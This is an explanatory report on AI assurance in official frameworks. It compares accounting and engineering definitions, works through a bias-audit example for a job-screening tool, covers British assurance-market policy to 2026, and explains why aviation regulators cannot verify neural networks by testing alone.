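# AI assurance in official frameworks: what regulators mean by it, and how explainability, fairness, security and trust are to be shown

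## What assurance means and which goals the official documents list

AI assurance means gathering, judging and communicating evidence about an artificial intelligence system so that other people can have justified confidence in it. Governments, regulators and standards bodies borrowed the term from accounting and engineering, and use it in overlapping but different senses. They have also published lists of properties an AI system should have, such as fairness, security and explainability, and assurance should show whether a particular system has them.

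A firm might want to use a vendor's AI tool that reads each job application and either passes it to a recruiter or rejects it. The firm's managers need to know whether the tool picks people who can do the job, whether using it would break discrimination or data protection law, and whether the vendor's claims about it are true. Applicants need to know that a tool took part in the decision, roughly which factors it used, and how to challenge a rejection. A regulator needs to know whether this firm and many others like it are obeying the law.

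All of them have trouble finding out on their own, because they lack the information, the expertise or both. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), has a table of what each group needs. Executives need evidence from vendors before they deploy a system. Affected people need to understand enough about it to exercise their rights. Regulators need the mandate, skills and resources to manage the risks. The table also gives each group a role in demonstrating that systems deserve trust, except for affected individuals, whose entry reads "N/A", so the applicants depend entirely on evidence that other people produce.

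### The five elements from accounting

Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so an independent accountant examines the accounts and reports on them. IAASB, the international board that writes the standards for this work, describes an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner collects enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for it. CDEI adopted the five elements of the board's framework as a model for AI.

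An engagement needs three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users of the report. For the screening tool, the firm is responsible for how it screens, an outside assessor is the practitioner, and the users might be the firm's board, the regulator or the applicants. The responsible party can be one of the users but not the only one. If the recruitment department orders a test and nobody else relies on the result, even an excellent test lacks this element. The responsible party and the users may still belong to the same organisation. ICAEW's *The five elements*, from the English chartered accountants' institute, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about an operation that managers run. If a report could have many readers with different interests, IAASB lets the practitioner limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant interests in common,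 which could easily exclude rejected applicants.

The subject matter has to be identifiable and open to consistent evaluation. "Our AI" is too vague, but "the decisions that version 4 of the tool made on applications for warehouse jobs between January and June" would do. The dates are needed because a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period the practitioner examined, not whether the process will keep working the same way. If the vendor updates the model in July, the report does not cover the new version.

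Criteria are the benchmarks for the evaluation. IAASB wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them. It rules out vague descriptions of expectations, such as "the tool should be fair". In the board's example, one evaluator measures customer satisfaction by counting the complaints that the company resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another counts repeat purchases within three months, and the two can reach different verdicts on the same company. An assessor who finds no suitable criteria for the whole subject may still find some for a part of it. For instance, there may be no agreed benchmark for fair hiring, but a usable one for the pass rates of women and men. The report may then have to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. If criteria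 are unsuitable for a strong conclusion, the assessor cannot use them for a weaker one either.

Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor evidence. For example, the firm would learn little about warehouse applicants in Leeds from a million test applications by office workers in another country. The IAASB generally rates evidence from outside the responsible party above evidence from inside it, and direct observation above answers to questions, though there are exceptions. An assessor therefore gets better evidence by running the tool on real applications than by reading the vendor's summary of its own tests.

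Finally, the practitioner states a conclusion in a written report. Accountants recognise two levels of assurance. With *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gives a positive opinion, for example that the firm has stated its pass rates correctly in all material respects. With *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material error. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. None of the official definitions of AI assurance discussed below includes these levels, so a firm that buys "AI assurance" would benefit from asking which one it is getting.

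The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) contains a case very close to the screening tool, but it has two gaps when judged against the accountants' elements. A growing company has built an AI system to sift job candidates. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the staff, obtains data and access, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the system favours candidates who live in a certain area, and home addresses may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then recommends changes and helps the developers to make them. The IAASB would class that help as consulting, and it warns that auditors who provide other services to a client may end up reviewing their own work, as this auditor would if it returned to test the repaired system. The case also gives no criterion for how large an effect of location would be too large.

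### Justified confidence in a claim

Engineers use the word differently. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". This edition replaced one from 2019.

That definition depends on the term "claim", which the standard defines strictly. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the value of an unambiguously defined property stays within certain limits for a stated time and under stated conditions. It must also set a limit on the uncertainty. One example is "For warehouse applications between January and June, women pass at no less than 80% of the rate at which men pass, with 95% confidence." "The tool is fair" does not qualify, because it states no limits, time or conditions.

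An argument must explain why the evidence supports the claim. A log of test results, for example, is not enough without reasons to think that the test applications resemble the real ones and that the tool tested is the one in use. An *assurance case* is an auditable document that contains the claim, the argument and the evidence. The standard requires the argument to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

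The engineering definition does not require the accountants' three parties. It includes no reader or independent examiner, so the vendor's own engineers could in principle assemble good grounds for confidence. But it also covers the future ("will be achieved"), whereas an accountant's report on a process ordinarily stops at the end of the period. The firm wants an outsider's assurance that will also hold for the people who apply next month.

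### Four official definitions

The UK government defines assurance most broadly, as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how a system works. Evaluating means assessing its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in standards or guidance. Communicating, the distinctive requirement, covers reports, dashboards, public statements and, in the longer term, certificates. A vendor that tests its tool thoroughly but tells nobody does not meet this definition. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) keeps the same three verbs and adds that developers, deployers and outside providers can all carry out assurance.

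In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) *Glossary of Terms* (2024) treats assurance as the product of certain practices. These can give people "justified confidence" that a system does what its makers claim and deserves trust in the setting where people use it. This definition draws on both traditions. NTIA took "justified confidence" from the research organisation MITRE, which had it from the software standards, and it also credits CDEI's roadmap. The American wording adds a double test, because a system can work as claimed without being trustworthy. Suppose a vendor claims only that its tool ranks applicants as the firm's recruiters did last year. The claim may be true and the evidence for it strong, but if the recruiters were prejudiced, the tool is not trustworthy. The system must also meet both tests "in context", so good results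 from hiring at a call centre do not establish how well the tool will work at a warehouse.

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines safety assurance as the activities and artifacts that provide "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". The other definitions do not mention acceptable risk, so an assessor could meet them by measuring, evaluating and communicating a danger that was still too great to allow. Under the FAA's definition, someone must also justify accepting the risk. Its subject is much narrower, however. The agency puts the ethical use of AI outside the roadmap's scope and considers bias only where it affects safety, as with a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. A similar definition for recruitment would not cover a tool that unfairly rejected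 women but put nobody in danger.

The current international definition, from ISO/IEC/IEEE, covers systems and software in general and has no special clause for AI. It requires the most precision, because only a claim with a defined property and stated limits can have assurance. It does not specify which claims are worth making, so a vendor can choose one that is easy to support.

The definitions also differ on what kind of thing assurance is. The British define it as a process, NTIA as the product of certain practices, the FAA as a body of activities and documents, and the engineers as a set of grounds for believing a claim. A vendor who says its tool "has AI assurance" could mean that somebody ran some tests or that there is good reason to believe a particular claim, so the firm should find out which.

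### Trust and trustworthiness

CDEI bases its account of assurance on the difference between *trustworthiness*, which is whether something deserves trust, and *trust*, which is whether people in fact trust it. If the firm relies on a bad screening tool, its trust is misplaced and applicants may suffer. If it refuses a good tool out of suspicion, which CDEI calls unjustified mistrust, it loses the benefit of the tool. The purpose of assurance is to produce *justified trust*, where people trust a tool that deserves it. CDEI has no name for the case where nobody trusts a bad tool, but this is also a good result, and CDEI allows for it when it writes of helping people to direct their "trust or distrust accordingly".

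On this account an organisation has two problems to solve. The first, which CDEI calls the information problem, is finding out reliably whether the system is trustworthy. The second, the communication problem, is getting the evidence to the people who need it in a form they can use. An organisation can solve one without solving the other. For example, a 200-page technical file may satisfy the regulator but mean nothing to an applicant, while a green badge on the recruitment page is easy to understand but may have no evidence behind it.

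### The goals on six lists

Calling a system trustworthy means little until someone states which properties it must have. Official bodies have drawn up many lists of such properties, which they call principles, characteristics or requirements. All of these are goals, meaning properties that an AI system should have under a given framework.

The most important lists of goals include those in the UK's 2023 white paper on AI regulation and the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the same year. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Singapore's list is in AI Verify, a testing framework.

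EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, places the expert group's goals inside a larger scheme of four building blocks. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI, from 2024, EASA developed guidance on "learning assurance" (evidence about how a model learned from its data), explainability and an ethics-based assessment. The ethical part comes from the expert group, and *Certification of AI systems by 2025* (Lopez, 2021) described how applications in aviation would have to satisfy all seven of the group's requirements. EASA (2026) opened the third issue for comment until August 12, 2026.

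| List | Goals | Explainability | Fairness | Security | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, white paper | Safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; contestability and redress | Shares an item with transparency | Own item | Shares an item with safety and robustness | Not on the list |
| NIST | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, with control of harmful bias | Shares an item with interpretability | Own item | Shares an item with resilience | Overall aim ("trustworthy") |
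| EU expert group | Accountability; transparency; human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; technical robustness and safety; societal and environmental well-being; privacy and data governance | Part of transparency | Shares an item with diversity and non-discrimination | Part of robustness | Overall aim ("trustworthy") |
| EASA | Trustworthiness analysis (safety, security, ethics); AI assurance; human factors; safety risk mitigation | In AI assurance and in human factors | In the ethics-based assessment | Own assessment | Overall aim ("trustworthiness") |
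| AI Verify | Transparency; explainability; repeatability; safety; security; robustness; fairness; data governance; accountability; human agency and oversight; inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being | Own item | Own item | Own item | Not on the list |
| OECD | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Shares an item with transparency | Part of human rights and democratic values | Shares an item with robustness and safety | Overall aim ("trustworthy") |

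Every list includes fairness, security and explainability, but the lists divide the goals differently. A good result for "transparency" would cover explanations under the EU guidelines but not under AI Verify. NIST pairs transparency with accountability, while the UK and the OECD pair it with explainability. Nobody can therefore compare two systems assessed against different lists by counting the goals each has met.

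The lists do not all include the same goals. Only the British list has a separate item for contestability, which may be the most useful item for a rejected applicant. The British list has no item for privacy, but data protection law still applies to the tool. NIST's list begins with validity, meaning whether the system does what it is for, and a firm would be foolish to leave this out.

Lists of goals also change when one document restates another's. Among its examples of certification, CDEI described a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute scheme that certifies systems against the OECD's five principles. CDEI listed these as explainability, fairness, accountability, robustness and data quality. The OECD has no principle of data quality, and CDEI's list omits the OECD principle on growth and well-being. A buyer who saw "OECD principles" on such a certificate would need to check which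 principles it covered.

Trust is usually the intended result of a framework rather than one of its listed goals, though some documents do list it. NTIA quotes the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, which name safety, security and trust as three principles. An audit framework from the non-profit ForHumanity, described by CDEI, has trust as a category beside bias, privacy, ethics and cybersecurity. However, an assessor cannot measure trust by examining the screening tool, because trust is an attitude of the people who deal with the tool. The assessor would have to study the recruiters and the applicants.

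### From a goal to evidence

A goal such as fairness is too vague for accountants to accept as a criterion, so someone has to define it precisely before anyone can gather evidence. The UK government gives the example of a bias audit, which examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair bias. The government matches types of technical standard to the questions the auditor must answer: what "bias" and "fairness" mean in this setting, which methods and metrics will measure them, and what result is acceptable for safe deployment, including whether some bias is acceptable.

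For the screening tool, the goal could be fairness. The criterion, or stated benchmark, would be that women and men who apply for the same job should pass the screening at similar rates. The metric, a quantity that anyone can compute from the records, would be the women's pass rate divided by the men's. The threshold would be the lowest acceptable value of that metric, which the firm could set at 0.8. The evidence would be the record of the tool's decisions.

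Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and the tool passes 120 of the women and 240 of the men. The pass rates are 30% and 40%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the tool misses the threshold of 0.8. If the firm had picked 0.7, the same tool with the same records would have passed. The sample is also rather small. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.63 to 0.90, so the tool's long-run ratio could well lie on either side of 0.8. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the interval shrinks to about 0.71 to 0.79, which is entirely below 0.8, so the tool clearly fails. Having enough data to settle the question is what the accountants mean by sufficient evidence, and the need for it is why the engineers include a limit on uncertainty in the claim.

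Each step loses part of the goal. A tool that passed applicants by lottery would score close to 1 on this metric, but it would be useless to the firm and maddening to the applicants. So the assessor needs other metrics for other goals, and an argument that each metric captures its goal. Some goals cannot be taken through every step. CDEI holds that nobody can give a formal, mathematical guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair. Where harms are uncertain or hard to observe, it favours impact assessments, which rely on expert judgement.

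The threshold is the hardest step to adopt from an outside source. Arithmetic can show that the ratio is 0.75, but someone has to decide whether that is good enough, which means deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate. A firm that decides this alone is choosing the standard it will be judged by. Technical standards could settle part of the decision for the firm. In 2025, however, the UK government reported that standards for AI systems and for their assurance were still developing, which left it unclear what requirements either should have to meet.

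## The United Kingdom: evidence of trustworthiness supplied by a market

British policy relies on a market to produce most of the evidence that AI systems are trustworthy. Regulators decide which outcomes they want in their own sectors, within the five general principles of the 2023 white paper. Companies, professional firms and researchers then compete to show whether a particular system delivers those outcomes.

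One argument for this arrangement is that people use AI for many different things. An AI component in a medical device needs far stricter evidence than a chatbot that recommends content in a media app, and CDEI expects each sector's regulator to be well placed to judge that sector's risks. If the government set detailed rules for everyone too early, it might also set the standards too low.

CDEI warned that central regulators working alone would lack the capacity to keep up with demand, and that outsiders would have little reason to believe developers who assessed only themselves. Independent providers can employ the data scientists, auditors and risk experts that a warehouse company, for example, has no reason to keep on staff. Regulators can then save their limited resources for cases that are dangerous, contentious or new. Buyers can match the evidence to the risk by weighing the cost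 of assurance against the harm of trusting a bad system and the benefits lost by rejecting a good one. A firm whose recruiters still read every application needs less evidence than one whose tool rejects thousands of people without human review. Britain also had a precedent for such a market in cyber security, an industry that employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

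### Checking against a standard or asking open questions

In April 2021, eight months before its roadmap, CDEI sorted the available techniques into two families. Its *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) defines *compliance assurance* as comparing a system with an existing standard, and *risk assurance* as an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it could do.

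For the screening tool, a compliance question would be whether women pass at no less than 80% of the men's rate. Anyone with the records and the standard should get the same answer. A risk question would be what could go wrong if the firm used the tool for warehouse jobs. Somebody might notice that the tool gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in employment, which would hurt people who have cared for children or parents, even though no standard covers such gaps.

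CDEI considered independent third parties essential for compliance assurance. In risk assurance they may bring expertise or a fresh view, but the person running the exercise, often an executive, makes the final judgement, so independence is optional. CDEI complained that people confuse the two kinds of assurance. Some expect an impact assessment to prove compliance, which makes it long and burdensome, and others expect an audit to discover harms nobody has thought of. CDEI recommended that developers first look for problems themselves, for example through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. An outside body should then test that work.

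The boundary between risk assurance and compliance checks moves as standards appear. CDEI counted bias audits as risk assurance and gave the example of submitting two equally good CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and the other under a South Asian-sounding name. If a regulator set the largest acceptable difference between the two results, the same experiment would become a compliance check.

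The December 2021 roadmap replaced the two families with a spectrum, from impact assessment for uncertain harms to formal verification for properties that someone can state exactly. CDEI described nine techniques, applied here to the screening tool:

| Technique | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before launch, the firm asks who might lose out and how |
| Impact evaluation | A year later, the firm asks what actually happened to applicants |
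| Risk assessment | The firm asks what could disrupt its own business, such as bad publicity |
| Bias audit | An assessor compares the tool's inputs and decisions across groups of applicants |
| Compliance audit | An assessor checks whether the firm followed its own policies and the law |
| Certification | An independent body attests that the tool has met a published standard |
| Conformity assessment | The vendor shows before sale, through tests or inspection, that the tool meets specified expectations |
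| Performance testing | A tester measures the tool against a preset figure, such as an error rate |
| Formal verification | A specialist proves mathematically that the software has a stated property |

An impact assessment can be quite structured even though its subject is vague. The Canadian government requires its departments to answer 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation before they automate a decision. The answers, which still depend on people's judgment, produce a score for the system's level of impact.

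CDEI denies that anyone can formally guarantee fair outputs. This follows from the limits of formal verification, which works on subjects that people can measure objectively and with a high degree of certainty, but fails on ambiguous, subjective or uncertain ones. A specialist might be able to prove that the tool's score never changes when only the applicant's name changes. But the tool could still favour certain postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The specialist could add properties about postcodes to the proof, and people would still disagree about whether the full list amounted to fairness. A fair distribution in marketing is also very different from a fair one in medicine. CDEI's claim doesn't rule out proofs about particular properties that bear on fairness.

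Performance tests are similarly limited, because they show whether a system meets its requirements but not whether those requirements were right. CDEI notes that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, which is its main reason for wanting risk and impact assessments alongside tests.

### The 2025 roadmap

By September 2025 the UK had a market for AI assurance, but the government admitted that the quality of the assurance being sold was "currently unclear". It named four barriers to improving the market.

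The first was quality. Certificates in AI assurance already existed, but buyers had difficulty judging them, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued one. The World Privacy Forum suggested that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. Skills were also scarce. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law and governance, and research with the Alan Turing Institute found that providers trained their auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Providers also struggled to get information about the systems they assessed. Finally, innovation was slow because firms had weak incentives to invent new methods and few places to work on them with AI developers. The government's Fairness Innovation Challenge had already given over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits in fields including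 recruitment.

To improve the quality of assurance, the government considered certifying or registering the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with the people.

It rejected process certification for now as slow, expensive and possibly misleading. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, took an average of six months to a year, and the cost deterred many firms. Assurance firms also combine processes differently for each client. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate for a bias audit might imply a consensus that does not exist and make the method harder to update.

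The breadth of the market made accreditation difficult. The government thought it would be hard to write general requirements for firms whose services range from reading policy documents to testing models, and there were few standards to accredit them against. UKAS was still only piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

Professional certification avoids some of these problems because people can learn a new method when the old one goes out of date. But certification needs courses and qualifications that barely exist, and the government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated body. It decided to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need. Auditing could then be the first specialism with its own certificate, since it is relatively mature.

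The government left certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, but said its approach would complement a certification regime if one emerged. This is a large omission for the firm with the screening tool, because the tool is what rejects people. The firm may one day be able to hire a registered auditor, but the plan offers no government-backed certificate for the tool.

### The size of the market

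The government counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. It puts their gross value added (the value of what they produce, minus what they buy in to produce it) at about £1.01 billion in 2024. The government says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. This figure depends on barriers to widespread AI adoption coming down, so it is better read as a hopeful scenario than as a forecast.

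These estimates come from economic analysis by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published its first study of the market in November 2024. The roadmap also cites that study for a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling it with the 524. The larger number probably includes companies that do assurance as a sideline or on their own systems, because the roadmap says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. The workforce averages about 24 people per company across 524 companies, but would average 78 across 161. The difference between the two counts matters for estimating how much independent checking takes place, though none of these figures measures the quality of assurance work.

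### The consortium, the fund and the new government

DSIT launched the planned consortium in June 2026, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the core members as BCS, UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. Companies have a separate advisory group, led by the trade association techUK. BSI will help define what a competent auditor is, and it has an interest of its own because it sells an algorithm auditing service.

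In its first year the consortium must deliver the skills framework, the code with a registration process, and the requirements on access to information. It must also make recommendations on data standards, alignment with other countries and the future of the profession. The first three were under way in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has moved more slowly. It is meant to pay for new ways of assuring highly capable systems, and OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) mentions research, pilot projects and prototypes. The government planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still inviting people to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests no company had yet won a grant.

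By then, part of the plan had become an institution, the Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the national institute for the science of measurement. According to the notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), the Centre is to speed up the creation of testing tools, research performance measures and help industry validate new assurance products. The contract was to run for four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded it without competition, stating on Find a Tender that there was no reasonable alternative supplier. NPL calls the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the Centre would deliver the fund. These descriptions do not make clear how much of the £11 million will reach assurance companies.

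Andy Burnham's government, which took office in 2026, has let this work continue and kept Narayan in his post, now with a seat at the cabinet table. Its main AI announcement of the autumn, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), focuses on security, chiefly cyber defences and preparations for incidents involving AI agents. It also promises details of support for "AI verification", meaning checks on claims about how developers built and tested their systems. This overlaps with assurance but does not renew the commitment to the 2025 plan.

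### Payment, access and standards

The company being assessed usually chooses and pays its assessor. CDEI warned in 2021 that a company can commission assurance only on the aspects that help its reputation, which it called ethics washing. The screening tool's vendor might pay for a cyber security test it expects to pass and never ask for a bias audit. CDEI also pointed out that mature assurance systems can fail, citing the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis and were paid by the companies that issued them.

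The government's answer is professional ethics. BCS says the new code should embed standards of "behaviour, independence and accountability". That could help an honest auditor resist a client, but the code is voluntary, and the client can still hire someone else, narrow the scope or keep a bad result private. The roadmap contains no duty to publish. CDEI had asked for more. It wanted clear requirements covering all the relevant risks, and organisations to be accountable for meeting them. Regulators would have to provide most of this.

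A better defence of the market is that parties other than the vendor can also ask for assurance. Investors now require assurance evidence before investing, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers have begun to write it into contracts, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). An insurer that must pay discrimination claims has a good reason to want an accurate bias audit. However, techUK represents companies that sell these services, so it may be optimistic about demand. Rejected applicants also still have no way to commission assurance themselves.

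Even an honest and well-paid assessor needs access to the system. The UK government lists what an assessor may need to see:

- the limits of what the system is for
- its inputs and outputs
- the algorithm and its parameters
- the arrangements for monitoring and changing it
- the records of how the firm governs it

Some assurance jobs require full access to a system's inner workings, while others require only documents. Clients may refuse access because they fear losing trade secrets, or because they do not know what the assessor needs and worry about handing over too much. Privacy can also limit what an assessor can check. If the firm follows good practice and never records applicants' ethnicity, an assessor cannot directly compare pass rates between ethnic groups.

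The consortium's list of information requirements should help clients who are willing to be examined but unsure what information to provide. For clients with secrets to protect, the government points to secure enclaves, protected environments in which an evaluator can work on a system. The AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, has piloted them with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Neither measure will help with clients who simply prefer not to be examined. The government says only that it will "explore levers" to put the resulting guidelines into practice.

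Unfinished standards may be the most serious of the three problems, because they affect even an honest assessor with full access. CDEI wrote in 2021 that AI "auditing" without accepted standards was closer to advice, and that certification without a standard could create false confidence. The standards were still unfinished in 2025. A register of auditors would let the firm check that its assessor is competent, but two competent assessors could still use different measures of bias and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

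The official response is to standardise measurement first. CDEI thought people could agree on how to measure bias, but were very unlikely to agree on how much bias is acceptable except within a particular context. The Centre for AI Measurement fits this approach. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri suggest that common methods could also come from Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free evaluation software, which several other national institutes already use. They admit that supporting the wider market would take the Institute beyond its current remit. If CDEI is right, regulators or industry bodies will have to set thresholds for each use before the market can produce compliance assurance on bias.

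### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The AI Security Institute has none of the commercial weaknesses just described. The state pays for it, it has over a hundred technical experts, and developers don't choose it over competitors. Since 2023 leading developers have voluntarily let it test new models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel them.

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI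 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its request, and The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that the Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was presumably longer for Mythos 5.1.

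The Institute lost access to evidence at the US government's request and regained it when that government changed its mind. Nobody had questioned the Institute's competence or independence. If a well-funded public body can lose access this way, a small assurance firm has little hope of examining an unwilling developer.

The comparison is limited because a firm that hires an assessor normally wants the report and has a reason to give access, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the Institute voluntarily. The dispute also concerned a few of the most advanced models, with national security at stake, while a product such as a recruitment tool is unlikely to draw the White House's attention. According to the roadmap, the Institute's work covers security risks from advanced AI, not assurance in general. The episode is therefore strong evidence about assurance that no contract or law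 requires, but much weaker evidence about ordinary commercial assurance.

The day after the Telegraph's report, the minister recalled in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors to enforce them. This is a good argument for public inspection, but the government's policy leaves most of the checking to hired assessors. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The four measures listed first in that day's Cabinet Office announcement include better reporting of serious AI incidents, but no power to demand a model before its release.

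## Aviation regulators: justification that the risk is acceptable

An airline cannot carry passengers with new safety equipment until the aviation regulator has approved it. British AI policy mostly leaves out this power over products. The developer must supply the evidence, so the regulator can refuse approval without proving that the equipment is dangerous. The FAA's rules require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable.

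The AI involved so far is fairly modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warnings as a likely first application in Europe, followed by systems that detect other air traffic.

### Hazards, levels and traced requirements

Engineers first identify how a system could fail. For example, a system that uses a camera to find the runway and guide the pilot towards it might show the runway in the wrong place, or stop working just before touchdown. Engineers then class each failure by its consequences as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. The class determines the *design assurance level*, from A for catastrophic failures to E for harmless ones, and a higher level requires more rigorous development and checking.

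The level depends on the aircraft and how people use it, as well as on the software. An error in the runway's position matters less on a clear day, when the pilot can see the runway, than in fog. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control, because society accepts more risk from small drones than from airliners.

The developer then writes requirements for the aircraft, derives requirements for each system from them, and continues down to individual items of software. Each piece of code should trace back to a requirement, and each requirement should have tests. Reviewers can therefore find code that no requirement explains, which may do something nobody intended. Testers also check how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch could hide an error.

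All of this assumes that a designer can explain every part of the design, but nobody can do that for a neural network. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network finds the runway in example photographs. An engineer cannot trace a requirement such as "locate the runway to within ten metres" to particular weights, or justify a weight by pointing to a requirement. In the FAA's analysis, the trained network takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. Engineers can use ordinary methods to verify that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network does what the aircraft needs it to do.

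Other checks also fail for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single photograph could achieve 100% coverage, so coverage is useless as a measure of testing. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour.

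### Three billion hours without a failure

For the most dangerous failures, developers can't replace the explanations with testing, because the tests would take far too long. The customary limit for a catastrophic failure on a large aircraft is about one per billion flight hours. If a system fails at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, testers need a failure-free trial so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without failing. Setting e^(−T/1,000,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives T = 1,000,000,000 × ln 20, or about three billion hours.

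Completing the test would take about 340,000 years with one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years with a thousand aircraft. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion flight hours. The testers might also have to start again after a significant change to the software.

The same calculation gives very different answers at the lower levels:

| Worst failure | Level | Customary limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
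|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |

A fleet of 34 aircraft could finish the level C trial in a year, so testing can provide quite strong evidence about less critical systems. The test flights still have to resemble those on which airlines will use the system.

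Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary programs at NASA, before the current kind of AI existed, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the popular remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers can make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and nobody could test for long enough to establish that the failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs could also fail on the same cases.

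Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has only about an even chance of running for another 10,000 hours without failure. Anyone who is confident about the next billion hours after a trial of practical length must have been nearly as confident before the trial began.

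Aviation regulators accept hand-written level A software without a measured failure rate because they can examine the requirements, reviews and tests behind it. With a neural network, they can rely on much less of this evidence, because the developer cannot trace the network's behaviour to its requirements. The developer also cannot test the network for long enough to measure a failure rate.

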